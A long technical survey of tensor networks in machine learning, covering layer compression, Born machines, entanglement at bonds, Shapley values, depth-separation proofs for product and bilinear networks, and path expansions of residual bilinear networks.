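The chain is clearly a better way to compress this layer than limiting the matrix rank. The row for bond dimension 1 is puzzling because a layer with only 144 numbers adds just 1.6 percentage points to the error. Novikov and colleagues trained the new layer and the remaining fully connected layers from scratch, so the later layers may have learned to do much of what the original layer did. The result is better evidence of how little the network depended on this layer than of what the original weights did.

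The bonds are also hard to interpret, because the digits come from the numbering of the neurons. A different numbering would leave the network's function unchanged but could completely change the bond dimensions. The chain stores only a linear map, and all the interactions between inputs come from the ReLUs outside it.

Hamreras, Singh and Orus (2025), in *Tensorization is a powerful but underexplored tool for compression and interpretability*, argue that the bonds are nevertheless worth studying. (Two of the three work at Multiverse Computing, a company that uses tensor networks to compress models.) Replacing the two weight layers of a small MNIST network with tensor networks cut its parameters by 70% and lowered its accuracy from 98.22% to 97.79%. They point out that applying the cores one at a time turns the layer into a sequence of sparse linear layers. The numbers passing along a bond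 are then hidden values that an ordinary layer doesn't have.

To see whether these values meant anything, they trained another digit classifier with a bond of dimension 32. For each of the 32 values, they took the 100 test images where it was highest and the 100 where it was lowest, and found the most common digit in each group. In the purer group, that digit made up 83% of the images on average, and 100% for several values.

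This is weaker evidence than it may seem, because two ReLU layers came before the chain and may already have separated the digits well. Hamreras and colleagues don't claim that bond values are more selective than ordinary neurons. A change of gauge at the bond would also mix the 32 values and alter the purity figures without changing any output of the network, so the purity of a single value is not a property of the function the network computes. Hamreras and colleagues regard this gauge freedom as a source of additional views of the same layer.

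### Born machines

Quantum mechanics assigns an amplitude to each possible outcome of a measurement, and the outcome's probability is the square of the amplitude's size, a rule due to Max Born. Han, Wang and colleagues (2017), in *Unsupervised Generative Modeling Using Matrix Product States*, apply the same rule to images. A chain gives an amplitude Ψ(v) to each black-and-white image v, and the model's probability for that image is

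P(v) = Ψ(v)²/Z, where Z = Σ_v Ψ(v)².

The sum Z runs over every possible image, which is about 10^236 terms for 28 × 28 pixels. It is still easy to compute when the chain is in canonical form, because it equals the squared norm of the chain's tensor. Many other generative models, such as Boltzmann machines, have to approximate their normalising sum.

Sampling is exact too. When every core except the last is orthogonal, the last core alone gives the probabilities of black and white for the last pixel. The method draws a value for that pixel, multiplies the resulting vector into the neighbouring core, and gets the probabilities for the next pixel given the one already drawn. It repeats this step until it reaches the other end. A Boltzmann machine instead flips pixels at random many times and can get stuck near one kind of image.

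A toy dataset of 4 × 4 images shows what the bonds store. It contains 30 images, each made of either vertical bars or horizontal stripes. The trained chain learned the distribution almost perfectly, and all of a million samples were among the 30. With the pixels in row order, the bond after the first row had dimension 15. Fourteen possible first rows contain both colours, and each fixes the rest of the image because it occurs in only one pattern of bars. An all-white row and an all-black row allow exactly the same continuations, so they can share the fifteenth bond value.

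Handwritten digits were much harder. With 1,000 training images and bond dimensions of up to 800, the samples had blank margins and recognisable pen strokes, but many didn't look like digits. Han and colleagues suggest that a classifier can work from local details, while a generative model also has to represent how distant pixels vary together.

### Squares, signs and exact rank

A chain can also represent probabilities directly if all its entries are nonnegative. Such a chain is closely related to a hidden Markov model, in which an unseen state changes from step to step and each state produces one observed symbol. Glasser, Sweke and colleagues (2019), in *Expressive power of tensor-network factorizations for probabilistic modeling*, proved that neither this kind of model nor a Born machine is always more compact. They constructed distributions over 2N binary variables with these properties:

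| Bond dimension 2 is enough for | Another model needs at least |
|---|---|
| a nonnegative chain | as many as there are primes up to 2^(N+1), for a real Born machine |
| a real Born machine | N, for a nonnegative chain |
| a complex Born machine | N, for a real Born machine |

For 20 variables, the first row compares 2 with 309. These differ because taking the square root of each entry can raise a matrix's rank. A matrix with entries i + j has rank 2 at any size, because it is the sum of a matrix that depends only on i and one that depends only on j. The matrix of its square roots already has rank 3 at size 3 × 3.

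But these results are about exact representation. In the 3 × 3 table of square roots, the third singular value is about 0.0007 and the largest is 6.0, so a rank-2 table approximates it to within about 0.01%. Glasser and colleagues leave open how their comparisons change when approximation is allowed. They recommend a fourth model, the locally purified state, which adds an index to each core and sums the squared amplitudes over the added indices. With complex entries, it never needs a larger bond dimension than a nonnegative chain or a Born machine.

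### What the weights reveal

In these chains, each bond separates one group of pixels from another. Physicists measure the connection between two such groups with entanglement entropy. If σ_k are the singular values at a bond and p_k = σ_k²/Σσ², the entropy is

S = −Σ p_k ln p_k.

The entanglement entropy S is zero if there is only one nonzero singular value, and it can't exceed the logarithm of the bond dimension. Suppose two pixels are always the same colour, with both colours equally likely. Their amplitudes form a multiple of the identity matrix, which has two equal singular values, so S = ln 2. If all four combinations have the same amplitude, the pixels are independent, the matrix has rank 1, and S = 0.

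In a Born machine, however, a high entropy doesn't prove that two groups of pixels are related. Changing the sign of one of the four equal amplitudes leaves every probability unchanged, because the model squares the amplitudes. But the matrix then has two equal singular values, so S rises from 0 to ln 2 even though the pixels are still independent. Han and colleagues warn that training may introduce such signs and make the bonds larger than necessary.

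The bond dimensions in their digit model were small near the top and bottom of the image, where the pixels are always white, and large in the centre, where the digits vary most. They were also large at the left and right edges, even though those pixels are white too, because the chain runs through the image row by row and everything that connects one row with the next has to pass through the edge.

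Stoudenmire and Schwab describe a more direct way to see what a classifier uses from its input. They put the chain in canonical form around one core. The other cores compress the 10^59 entries of the image tensor into at most m² features for bond dimension m, and the central core computes the scores from these features. The chain determines exactly which subspace of the image tensor affects the scores at that core, but not the individual features, because the bases on the bonds can still be rotated.

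Recent work computes the importance of individual inputs, which doesn't depend on the gauge. The Shapley value of a feature is the average change in the output when that feature joins a set of others, over all orders in which the features could join. For n features, computing it directly requires the output for all 2^n subsets. In a tensor network, each feature's vector can be replaced with an "absent" version plus t times a "present" version. The output is then a polynomial in t, and the coefficient of t^s is the sum of the outputs for all subsets of size s. Shapley values weight subsets only by their size, so they can be computed from these sums, which can be recovered from the output at a few values of t.

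*Tractable Shapley Values and Interactions via Tensor Networks* (2025) uses this approach, which makes the number of evaluations proportional to n instead of 2^n. On small regression problems it was 25 to 1,000 times faster than estimates from random subsets, at similar accuracy. The values are exact for a tensor network fitted to imitate the original model, so their accuracy for the original model depends on how close the fit is. *SHAP Meets Tensor Networks* (2025) gives an exact method for models that already are tensor networks, of any shape. It also represents the data distribution as a tensor network, because the importance of a feature depends on which inputs are likely as well as on the model's weights.

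### Why these models stayed marginal

Pixel order was a problem from the start. When a chain follows the rows of a 14 × 14 image, two vertical neighbours are 14 places apart, and any connection between them has to pass through all the cores in between. Trees shorten these paths. *Machine learning with tree tensor networks, CP rank constraints, and tensor dropout* (2023) gives each pixel its own leaf and notes that the distances shrink further if each tensor joins more than two branches. With 1,024 pixels, the longest path has 1,023 bonds in a chain, 18 in a binary tree and 8 in a tree with four branches at each tensor. Still, two neighbouring pixels can be on opposite sides of the root. A grid of tensors would match the layout of the image, but contracting a grid exactly is #P-hard.

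Training time grows with the cube of the bond dimension, which makes this worse. Han and colleagues found that a chain could memorise about as many random patterns as its bond dimension. They also found that at a fixed bond dimension the fit steadily worsened as the patterns grew longer, so larger images need a larger bond dimension.

Stacking tensor networks had mixed results. Blagoveschensky and Phan (2020), in *Deep convolutional tensor network*, found that extra depth increased overfitting, and their models did badly at every depth on CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs. Žunkovič (2022), in *Deep tensor networks with matrix product operators*, reached an error of 0.49% on MNIST and 8.3% on Fashion-MNIST, a similar set of clothing images. Both datasets are easy, however, and in 2026 the survey *Quantum-inspired tensor networks in machine learning models* still found few tests on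 larger ones and called the practical potential of such classifiers unclear.

### A tree with copies of one input

Nie (2025), in *Deep Tree Tensor Networks*, scaled up by abandoning the separate leaf for each pixel. His network first cuts a photograph into patches and turns each into a vector with a linear map. It then applies a series of blocks that compute

x + B((A₁x) ⊙ (A₂x)),

where the matrices combine convolutions with ordinary linear maps. Each block is a bilinear layer plus a shortcut that carries its input forward. Unrolling L blocks gives a tree with 2^L leaves, and every leaf receives the same image.

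A network of this kind with 12.3 million parameters classified 77.2% of ImageNet photographs correctly, the same as ResNet-50, a standard ReLU network with 25 million parameters. Π-Nets, an earlier polynomial network of the same size, reached 65.2% after 90 passes through the data, while Nie's network reached 71.8% after 90 passes and 77.2% with more training. Adding layer normalisation raised the result from 77.2% to 79.4%, and a larger normalised network reached 82.4%, but the normalised networks are no longer polynomials, so these two results don't come from tensor networks.

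Nie also reports better results than earlier tensor networks on MNIST, with an error of 0.70%, but his comparison leaves out Žunkovič, whose error was lower. On Fashion-MNIST, Nie's error of 7.6% is lower than Žunkovič's.

These results show that a purely polynomial network can be useful on real photographs, but the polynomial has a very high degree. The 12.3-million-parameter network has 44 blocks, so its degree is 2^44, about 17.6 trillion. Nie calls the polynomial homogeneous, meaning that every term has this degree, but that would require a constant input because the shortcuts also pass on terms of lower degree. He hopes the design will encourage work on interpretability, but his experiments measure performance.

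In a chain with one leaf per pixel, no pixel is multiplied by itself. Since the cosine and sine of a pixel are independent functions, the classifier's function determines the whole tensor W, including the rank at every bond, and each bond separates one part of the image from another. A bilinear stack copies its input, so its function determines only the fully symmetrised tensor. Cutting a bond then separates some copies of the image from others, so the entanglement at that bond can't show which regions of the image depend on each other.

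The earlier two-layer example, y = x₁³x₂ − x₁x₂³, fits both forms. With one leaf for each variable, the leaves hold the powers of x₁ and x₂, and the tensor is a matrix with a 1 for x₁³x₂, a −1 for x₁x₂³ and zeros elsewhere. This matrix has rank 2, and the bond index distinguishes the term with x₁³ from the term with x₁. In the bilinear tree, the middle bond also has dimension 2, but it carries h₁ = x₁x₂ and h₂ = x₁² − x₂², each of which depends on both variables.

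Nie proves that this conversion is always possible with finite bond dimensions if each leaf holds all the powers of its variable up to 2^L. For his 44-block network, every leaf would need a vector of about 17.6 trillion entries, so in practice anyone who wants to interpret a deep bilinear stack has to work with the tree of copies.

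## Proofs that depth pays in product networks (from 2015)

A deep stack is worth keeping as a tree of small tensors only if its polynomial can't be written much more simply, for example as a short sum of products. *On the Expressive Power of Deep Learning* (Cohen, Sharir and Shashua, 2015) proved that such a short sum almost never exists for a close relative of the bilinear stack. The proof uses little more than matrix rank, but it assumes that each leaf of the tree receives a different part of the input. In a bilinear stack, all the leaves receive the same input, so only a weaker version of the result holds.

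### Convolutional arithmetic circuits

The networks in the proof are convolutional arithmetic circuits. The input consists of N patches, x₁ to x_N, such as small squares of an image, and the circuit applies the same M functions f₁, …, f_M to each patch. Its score for a label is

h(x₁, …, x_N) = Σ A(d₁, …, d_N) f_d₁(x₁) ⋯ f_d_N(x_N),

where each index d_i runs from 1 to M. Stoudenmire and Schwab's classifier has this form too, with single pixels as patches and the cosine and sine as its two functions.

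The coefficient tensor A has M^N entries, but the circuit never stores it. Instead, the circuit alternates between a linear map at each position, which mixes the channels (the numbers held at that position), and product pooling, which multiplies the values at neighbouring positions channel by channel. For two patches with feature vectors u and v, one round computes (Lu) ⊙ (Rv), the hidden part of a bilinear layer with two separate inputs.

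A shallow circuit pools all N positions at once. Each of its Z channels computes one linear function of each patch's features and multiplies the N results. Each channel therefore contributes an outer product of N vectors to A, which makes A a CP decomposition with Z terms. A deep circuit pools two positions at a time and has log₂ N hidden layers. Its A is a hierarchical Tucker decomposition, restricted so that at each node of the tree, a channel from one branch is multiplied only by the matching channel from the other.

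With enough channels, both circuits can represent any A. A shallow circuit with Z channels converts directly into a deep one with Z channels in every layer, which adds at most NZ² weights. The theorem is about converting a deep circuit into a shallow one.

### The theorem and its proof

Let r be the smaller of M and the number of channels in the deep circuit's first hidden layer. Cohen and colleagues proved that, for generic weights, A has CP rank at least r^(N/2), so a shallow circuit needs at least that many channels to compute the same function.

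With 16 patches and r = 10, this is 100 million channels. If M is 10 and every hidden layer has 10 channels, the deep circuit has 3,010 weights for one label, and the shallow one needs at least 16.1 billion. This result covers every weight setting except a set of volume zero, whereas most earlier results of this kind showed only that some functions need depth.

The proof unfolds A into a matrix, using the indices of the odd-numbered patches for the rows and those of the even-numbered patches for the columns.

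1. An outer product of vectors unfolds into a matrix of rank one. A CP decomposition with Z terms therefore unfolds into a matrix of rank at most Z, so the rank of the unfolding is a lower bound on the CP rank.
2. After the first pooling step, each channel for patches 1 and 2 has a coefficient matrix V diag(a) W^T, where V and W hold the first layer's weights for the two patches. For generic weights its rank is r.
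3. The next step multiplies the values for patches 1 and 2 by those for patches 3 and 4. The unfolding of this product is the Kronecker product of the two smaller matrices, which replaces each entry of the first matrix with that entry times the whole second matrix. Kronecker products multiply ranks, so the result has rank r².
4. The following linear map adds several such matrices with weights a₁, a₂ and so on, which could in principle cancel. But if a₁ = 1 and the other weights are 0, the rank is still r², so some r² × r² subdeterminant is nonzero. This subdeterminant is a polynomial in the weights. A polynomial that is nonzero somewhere is zero only on a set of volume zero, so for generic weights the rank is at least r².
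5. Every further round squares the rank. After log₂ N rounds it is at least r^(N/2).

The smallest interesting case has four patches and two functions. Suppose the circuit computes

(f₁(x₁)f₁(x₂) + f₂(x₁)f₂(x₂)) (f₁(x₃)f₁(x₄) + f₂(x₃)f₂(x₄)).

Each bracket has the 2 × 2 identity as its coefficient matrix. If (d₁, d₃) index the rows and (d₂, d₄) index the columns, the unfolding of A is the Kronecker product of two such identities, which is the 4 × 4 identity. This matrix has rank 4 = 2^(4/2), so a shallow circuit needs at least four channels. Four are enough, because multiplying out the brackets gives four products.

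The proof works because its unfolding splits every pair of patches that the first layer joins. If the rows instead stood for patches 1 and 2 and the columns for patches 3 and 4, the rank would be only 1, because the function is a product of one factor for each pair. That unfolding corresponds to a bond of the tree, where the number of channels limits the rank.

Because the argument uses matrix rank, it also rules out the kind of approximation in which two squared units approach a map of rank 3 as their terms grow without bound. A matrix of rank 4 is at least a fixed positive distance from every matrix of lower rank. In the example, all four singular values are 1 and the norm of A is 2, so any three-channel approximation has an error of at least 1 in the coefficients, or 50% of the norm. For other weights, the smaller singular values may be tiny, in which case the theorem still rules out arbitrarily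 good approximation by a small shallow circuit, but not an approximation that is good enough in practice.

Cohen and colleagues also calculated the cost of removing only some of the layers. For the circuit with 16 patches, four hidden layers and r = 10, the minimum widths are:

| Hidden layers in the replacement | Channels needed in its last hidden layer |
|---|---|
| 3 | 100 |
| 2 | 10,000 |
| 1 | 100,000,000 |

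The same bounds hold if the deep circuit shares weights across positions, as ordinary convolutional networks do. A shallow circuit that shares weights is much more restricted. It can represent only symmetric tensors, so exchanging any two patches leaves its output unchanged.

### Replacing products with ReLU

In *Convolutional Rectifier Networks as Generalized Tensor Decompositions*, Cohen and Shashua (2016) extended the analysis to ordinary convolutional networks by replacing the multiplication inside the outer product. Each entry ab becomes max(a, b, 0) for ReLU with max pooling, or max(a, 0) + max(b, 0) for ReLU with sum pooling. These networks have no coefficient tensor, so Cohen and Shashua analyzed a tensor containing the network's outputs on every combination of M template patches.

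With max pooling, a shallow replacement for some deep networks needs at least r^(N/2) · 2/(MN) channels, which is 1.25 million in the 16-patch example. But a single channel is enough for a set of weights with positive volume. If the values from one branch are always lower than those from the other, the maximum ignores them, and a small change in the weights doesn't alter this. In simulations, high ranks became more common as the deep network gained channels.

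ReLU networks with average pooling are more limited. A shallow one sums functions of single patches, so no two patches interact and the unfolding has rank at most 2. Deep ones can't represent every function either, whatever their width.

Cohen and Shashua concluded that product networks gain more from depth than ReLU networks do, and conjectured that they might outperform ReLU networks with better training methods. The theorems don't prove this conjecture, because they describe what each network can represent, not what it learns in training.

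### Which inputs can interact strongly

If the patches are split into two groups, h can be written as a sum of products, each made of one function of the first group and one of the second. The smallest possible number of products is the separation rank. It is 1 if the groups interact only through a single multiplication. Cohen and Shashua (2016) proved in *Inductive Bias of Deep Convolutional Networks through Pooling Geometry* that the separation rank equals the rank of the corresponding unfolding of A, provided that the functions f are linearly independent.

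In the 16-patch circuit, the separation rank is 10^8 between odd and even patches but at most 10 between the first eight patches and the last eight. The pooling order therefore determines which parts of an image can interact strongly. Pooling small squares favours interactions between neighbours, and pooling each pixel with its mirror images favours interactions across an axis of symmetry.

To test this, they generated 32 × 32 black-and-white images of irregular blobs with holes. One task was to decide whether a blob had few holes, which depends on neighbouring pixels, and the other whether it was left-right symmetric. With 20,000 training images and 4,000 test images per task, square pooling did better on the first task and mirror pooling on the second. ReLU networks showed the same pattern.

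A shallow circuit with 4,096 channels reached only about 62% accuracy on holes and 77% on symmetry, where guessing gives 50%. The patches were single pixels and the circuit shared its weights across positions, so each channel computed a^k b^(1024−k), where k is the number of pixels in the blob. The circuit could count these pixels but had no information about where they were. This is a simpler explanation for its failure than the theory the paper uses the result to support, so the result is weak evidence about the separation ranks of shallow networks in general.

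*Deep Learning and Quantum Entanglement* (Levine, Yakira and colleagues, 2017) redescribed these circuits in terms of entanglement. The rank of an unfolding can't exceed the product of the bond dimensions along any cut that separates the two groups of patches, and the entanglement entropy can't exceed the logarithm of that product. Cutting one bond of dimension 10 separates the two halves of the 16-patch circuit, so the entropy between them is at most ln 10, about 2.3. Separating odd from even patches requires cutting at least eight such bonds, which allows an entropy of up to 18.4. A narrow layer near the output therefore limits dependence between distant regions, while a narrow layer near the input limits dependence between neighbours.

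Training may not use all of this capacity. Razin, Maman and Cohen (2022), in *Implicit Regularization in Hierarchical Tensor Factorization and Deep Convolutional Neural Networks*, studied gradient descent on the same kind of tree and found a bias towards low rank at its bonds. In a product of several weights, the gradient for each weight contains the others as factors, so a component that starts small grows slowly while a few larger ones come to dominate. *Understanding Deep Learning via Notions of Rank* (2024) explains that these ranks measure how strongly a convolutional network connects distant regions of the input, so the bias favours local patterns.

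This matters because the theorem describes generic weights. If training left each leaf of the 16-patch circuit using only 2 of its 10 values, the unfolding rank would fall from 10^8 to at most 2^8 = 256. The result is also encouraging for methods that truncate bonds, though it applies to trees with a separate input at each leaf.

### When every leaf receives the same input

A bilinear stack's function determines only the symmetrised tensor, which can have a lower CP rank than the tree.

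The four-patch example shows the difference. If all four leaves receive the same input (x₁, x₂), and f₁ and f₂ pick out its two entries, the function becomes (x₁² + x₂²)². The tree's unfolding still has rank 4, but

(x₁² + x₂²)² = (8/9) [x₁⁴ + (½x₁ + ½√3 x₂)⁴ + (½x₁ − ½√3 x₂)⁴],

so three terms are enough.

A valid lower bound has to come from the symmetrised tensor. For a polynomial of degree four, the rank of its middle unfolding is the number of linearly independent second derivatives. Here these are

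12x₁² + 4x₂², 8x₁x₂ and 4x₁² + 12x₂²,

which are independent, so the rank is 3. The second derivatives of a single fourth power (l·x)⁴ are all multiples of (l·x)², so each term contributes at most 1. At least three fourth powers are therefore necessary.

The same method works for deeper stacks. Suppose the first layer computes q = x₁² + … + x_n² with n hidden units, and each later layer squares the result with one unit. Three layers then give q⁴, a polynomial of degree eight. A single wide layer would have to write q⁴ as a weighted sum of eighth powers of linear functions, each of which has a middle unfolding of rank 1. Bruce Reznick showed in 1992 that the middle unfolding of q⁴ has the highest rank possible for a symmetric tensor of this size, C(n+3, 4), which is the number of ways to choose four of n variables with repetition. The wide layer therefore needs at least that many units. *Decompositions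 of powers of quadrics* (Flavi, 2024) extends this bound to complex weights.

For n = 10, the stack has 12 hidden units and the single layer needs at least 715. Adding a bias to each linear function doesn't help, because the degree-eight terms come only from the parts without the bias. The table extends the example to other depths.

| Layers | Degree | Hidden units in the stack | CP rank of the unsymmetrised tree | Powers of linear functions needed, at least |
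|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| 2 | 4 | 11 | 100 | 55 |
| 3 | 8 | 12 | 10,000 | 715 |
| 4 | 16 | 13 | 10^8 | 24,310 |
| 5 | 32 | 14 | 10^16 | 2,042,975 |

Applying the theorem to the tree without symmetrising would give the fourth column, which is far too high for the function itself. The last column appears close to the exact answers where they are known. Flavi shows that, with complex weights, q² in ten variables needs exactly 56 fourth powers, one more than the bound. For q⁴ in three variables, the bound is 15 and the exact answer is 16.

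This bound is for one function, but step 4 of the earlier proof extends it to almost all stacks of the same shape. The determinant of the middle unfolding, with repeated rows and columns removed, is a polynomial in the stack's weights. It is nonzero for the weights that compute q⁴, so it is nonzero for generic weights. Almost every three-layer bilinear stack with n inputs and at least n hidden units in its first layer therefore needs at least C(n+3, 4) eighth powers. For large n, sharing the input makes this bound about 24 times smaller than the n⁴ terms for separate leaves, but it still grows as n⁴, so the depth separation still holds.

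The comparison is still somewhat unfair to the shallow network. A bilinear unit multiplies two different linear functions, so the natural one-layer equivalent multiplies eight different ones. The middle unfolding of such a product can have rank up to 70, the number of ways to choose which four factors go with the rows. For ten inputs, the guaranteed minimum therefore falls from 715 to 11 (715/70, rounded up). Writing out q⁴ takes 715 such products, so the number needed could be anywhere from 11 to 715. The same argument guarantees only two products at four layers and one at five, where the bound is trivial.

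The guarantee becomes strong again with more inputs. For n = 1,024 and three layers, the single layer needs at least 46 billion eighth powers or 658 million products, while the stack for q⁴ has 1,026 hidden units. So at realistic widths, a generic three-layer stack has no short list of products, and an explanation of its exact polynomial has to keep some intermediate values.

That conclusion concerns the polynomial on all possible inputs. If every input has length 1, q⁴ is always 1, and a constant can replace the whole stack. A high rank therefore doesn't show that a network does anything complicated on its data.

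### How many polynomials a deep network can reach

*On the Expressive Power of Deep Polynomial Neural Networks* (Kileel, Trager and Bruna, 2019) studies networks whose leaves share one input from the start. These networks alternate between applying a linear map and raising every entry to a fixed power. When that power is two, they are nearly bilinear stacks, since each product unit is a difference of two squared units. Kileel et al. point out that such networks don't correspond to hierarchical Tucker decompositions. With squares, each output is a weighted sum of squares of polynomials, which are themselves weighted sums of squares, and so on down to the input.

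They measure an architecture by its dimension, the number of independent directions in which the function can change as the weights vary. For example, a network with two inputs, two squared units and three outputs has 10 weights, and its outputs are three quadratics in two variables, with 9 coefficients in total. Its dimension is only 8 because all three outputs are combinations of the same two squares. The outputs are therefore linearly dependent, which imposes one equation on the coefficients.

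An architecture is "filling" if the set of polynomials it can compute has dimension equal to the number of coefficients, so the architecture imposes no algebraic constraint on them. Kileel and colleagues computed the smallest filling widths for networks with two inputs, one output and squared units. The single-layer figures below follow from a 1995 theorem of James Alexander and André Hirschowitz on sums of powers.

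| Degree | Hidden widths of a smallest filling network | Hidden units in total | Units in a single layer of powers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 3, 3, 2 | 8 | 5 |
| 256 | 3, 4, 8, 8, 8, 8, 8, 4 | 51 | 129 |

For generic polynomials in two variables, depth saves nothing at degree 8. At degree 256 it saves units but reduces the number of weights only from 387 to 342. A generic polynomial of that degree has 257 independent coefficients, so any architecture needs at least 257 weights to represent it. The large savings for q⁴ are possible because a deep stack represents a small, special set of polynomials, many of which have high rank.

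A narrow layer can keep this set from filling the space of polynomials of the right degree, however wide the other layers are. In a network with d₀ inputs, a single hidden layer of width 2d₀ − 2 (18 for ten inputs) does this once the network is deep enough. The restriction can also affect training. If an architecture's functions occupy zero volume in that space, they don't form a convex set, and Kileel and colleagues show that some convex loss then has arbitrarily bad local minima on them.

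The dimension also shows when different weights compute the same function. The freedom to rescale hidden units removes at least one dimension per unit. For widths 2, 3, 2 and 3, this leaves 13 dimensions. Networks with fourth-power activations reach 13, but those with squares reach only 10. The squares of three generic linear functions span all quadratics in two variables, so the first layer's three directions can be almost anything if the second layer compensates. *Activation degree thresholds and expressiveness of polynomial neural networks* (2024) studies how high the power must be before such losses disappear. Bilinear layers have degree two, the lowest nonlinear degree, where this ambiguity is most likely.

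## Writing a residual bilinear network as a sum of paths (2023)

Most of the stacks described so far pass on only each layer's output. Transformers and many image classifiers, including Nie's, instead add a layer's output to its input and pass on the sum. This shortcut is called a skip connection, and a network built this way is a residual network. Multiplying out its layers gives a sum of terms that differ in which layers they go through. If only a few terms mattered, one could explain the network by reading those.

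### Paths through attention layers

Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021) decomposed small transformers in this way in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*. A transformer first turns each token (a word or part of a word) into a vector. Each layer reads the current vector at each position and adds its own output to that vector. This running total is called the residual stream. At the end, an unembedding matrix turns it into a score for every possible next token.

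An attention layer consists of several heads that work in parallel. Head h has a pattern, in which A^h_pq says how much position p takes from position q, and a matrix W^h, which determines what it copies. If e_p is the starting vector at position p, the stream after one attention layer is

x_p = e_p + Σ_h Σ_q A^h_pq W^h e_q.

Once the attention patterns are known, the rest of the computation is linear, so a one-layer model's prediction splits into one direct path and one path for each head. With two layers, a path can go through no heads, one head in either layer, or one head in each layer. With 12 heads per layer, there are 1 + 24 + 144 = 169 paths.

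Each path is a table with one entry for each pair of tokens. The direct path mostly records which token tends to follow which, such as "Obama" after "Barack". A path through a head records how an earlier token changes the prediction. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, each table has 2.5 billion entries, so even a one-layer model is too large for a person to keep in mind, although its algorithm is fully understood.

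These transformers had no MLP layers, which hold about two thirds of the parameters in a standard transformer. Elhage and colleagues called this a major weakness of their work. The expansion relies on linear maps distributing over sums, a property that ReLU and similar functions lack.

### Adding one bilinear layer

Sharkey's 2023 note closes this gap for bilinear layers. Write B(u, v) for D((Lu) ⊙ (Rv)), the layer with two separate inputs. It is linear in each of them, so one can substitute the sum x_p for both and multiply out. The result has four kinds of term:

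| Term | What the layer multiplies |
|---|---|
| B(e_p, e_p) | the current token with itself |
| Σ A^h_pq B(W^h e_q, e_p) | what a head has copied, read by L, with the current token, read by R |
| Σ A^h_pq B(e_p, W^h e_q) | the same pair, with L and R exchanged |
| Σ A^h_pq A^h'_pr B(W^h e_q, W^h' e_r) | what two heads have copied, possibly from different positions |

The sums are over the heads and the earlier positions. Symmetrising the layer makes the second and third kinds equal, so they differ only in how the weights store them.

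Elhage and colleagues noticed that a single attention head which raises the scores of "keep … in mind" and "keep … at bay" must also raise "keep … in bay" and "keep … at mind". This is because the head's effect is the product of how strongly the current token attends to "keep" and how much "keep" favours each continuation. The mixed terms avoid this problem because they depend jointly on "keep" and the current token, so they can raise "mind" and lower "bay" after "in", and do the reverse after "at".

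The complete formula for the one-layer transformer adds the direct path and the attention paths to these four kinds of term. (The printed formula omits the unembedding matrix in front of the MLP terms, but it belongs there too.) With 12 heads, the stream that enters the bilinear layer has 13 parts, so the layer produces 13² = 169 products. The direct path and the 12 attention paths bring the total to 182 terms. These terms are exact for given attention patterns, but the patterns still come from a softmax.

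Sharkey left the formulas for two and more layers "as lengthy exercises for the reader". An attention layer with 12 heads multiplies the number of terms by 13, and a bilinear layer turns m terms into m + m². The 182 terms from the first layer therefore become 2,366 after attention in the second layer and 5,600,322 after the bilinear layer that follows.

### Several bilinear layers

Leaving out attention makes the deeper formulas easier to follow. Let each layer add a symmetrised bilinear map to its input, so that the first gives x₁ = x + B₁(x, x). The second layer adds B₂(x₁, x₁), and multiplying out gives

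x₂ = x + B₁(x, x) + B₂(x, x) + 2B₂(x, B₁(x, x)) + B₂(B₁(x, x), B₁(x, x)).

These five terms have degrees 1, 2, 2, 3 and 4. The factor 2 appears because either input of B₂ can be the one that passed through the first layer. Counting these two possibilities separately gives six ordered paths.

The last term is the plain stack, the function the same layers would compute without skip connections. At any depth, it is the only term of the highest degree. Dahlgren, Marchetti and Kohn (2026), in *Polynomial Residual Networks are Generically Identifiable*, prove a corresponding result for networks that apply the same polynomial to every hidden unit. Unless some unit of the plain network is always zero, the residual and plain networks have the same highest-degree part, up to a constant factor.

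Although "path" is the usual word, most of these terms are trees, because every bilinear layer joins two branches. If p ordered paths enter a layer, all p can skip it, and any ordered pair of them can meet in it. The number of paths therefore goes from p to p + p², which gives

1 → 2 → 6 → 42 → 1,806

for zero to four layers. The OEIS, an online encyclopedia of integer sequences, lists this sequence and notes that it counts trees with one or two branches at every node and all leaves at the same level. Its terms grow roughly as 1.598 raised to the power 2^L. Five layers have about 3.3 million paths, and for twelve layers the number of paths has 834 digits. Treating B(u, v) and B(v, u) as the same term leaves 2, 5, 20 and 230 different terms for one to four layers.

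The same recursion counts paths by degree. Let the power of t record the degree, so that the input is t, and replace p by p + p² at each layer. Two layers give t + 2t² + 2t³ + t⁴, and the next two follow in the same way:

| Layers | Degree 1 | Degree 2 | Degree 3 | Degree 4 | Degrees 5 to 8 | Degrees 9 to 16 | All |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 2 |
| 2 | 1 | 2 | 2 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 6 |
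| 3 | 1 | 3 | 6 | 9 | 23 | 0 | 42 |
| 4 | 1 | 4 | 12 | 30 | 628 | 1,131 | 1,806 |

The number of low-degree paths stays manageable, with one of degree two for each layer and two of degree three for each pair of layers. But in a four-layer network, only 47 of the 1,806 paths have degree four or less.

*Π-nets* (2020) had already used residual polynomial layers to reach far higher degrees in image classification. Its blocks have the form z + Cz + (Cz) ⊙ z, and it also used versions of higher degree. Stacking eight blocks of degree three gives a polynomial of degree 3⁸ = 6,561.

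### Counting coefficients

Even a single path can be too large to write out. Suppose the input is an image of 28 × 28 pixels, so that with the constant there are 785 inputs. After L layers, an output can contain every product of 2^L of these inputs, with repetition, which makes C(784 + 2^L, 2^L) different coefficients. The next table compares this with the number of weights if every layer has 784 hidden units:

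| Layers | Coefficients per output | Weights in all layers |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3.1 × 10⁵ | 1.8 million |
| 2 | 1.6 × 10¹⁰ | 3.7 million |
| 3 | 3.7 × 10¹⁸ | 5.5 million |

Storing the three-layer coefficients for one output would take about 15 million terabytes at four bytes each. About 99% of them belong to terms of degree eight, and one of the network's 42 paths, the plain stack, produces all of those.

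The number of weights grows only linearly with depth, and these 5.5 million numbers determine all the coefficients, so the coefficients can't vary independently. The factored form is therefore the better starting point for finding out what the network does. Splitting the network into paths is also optional. A layer with a constant input can pass values on unchanged, so a residual stack fits the same tree of small tensors as a plain one.

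### What can be computed without a list

Many questions about the terms can be answered without listing them. For example, if the pixels of a given image are multiplied by a number t and the constant is left unchanged, the output is a polynomial in t whose coefficients are the contributions of each degree. A three-layer network has degrees zero to eight, so nine runs with different values of t are enough to recover all the contributions.

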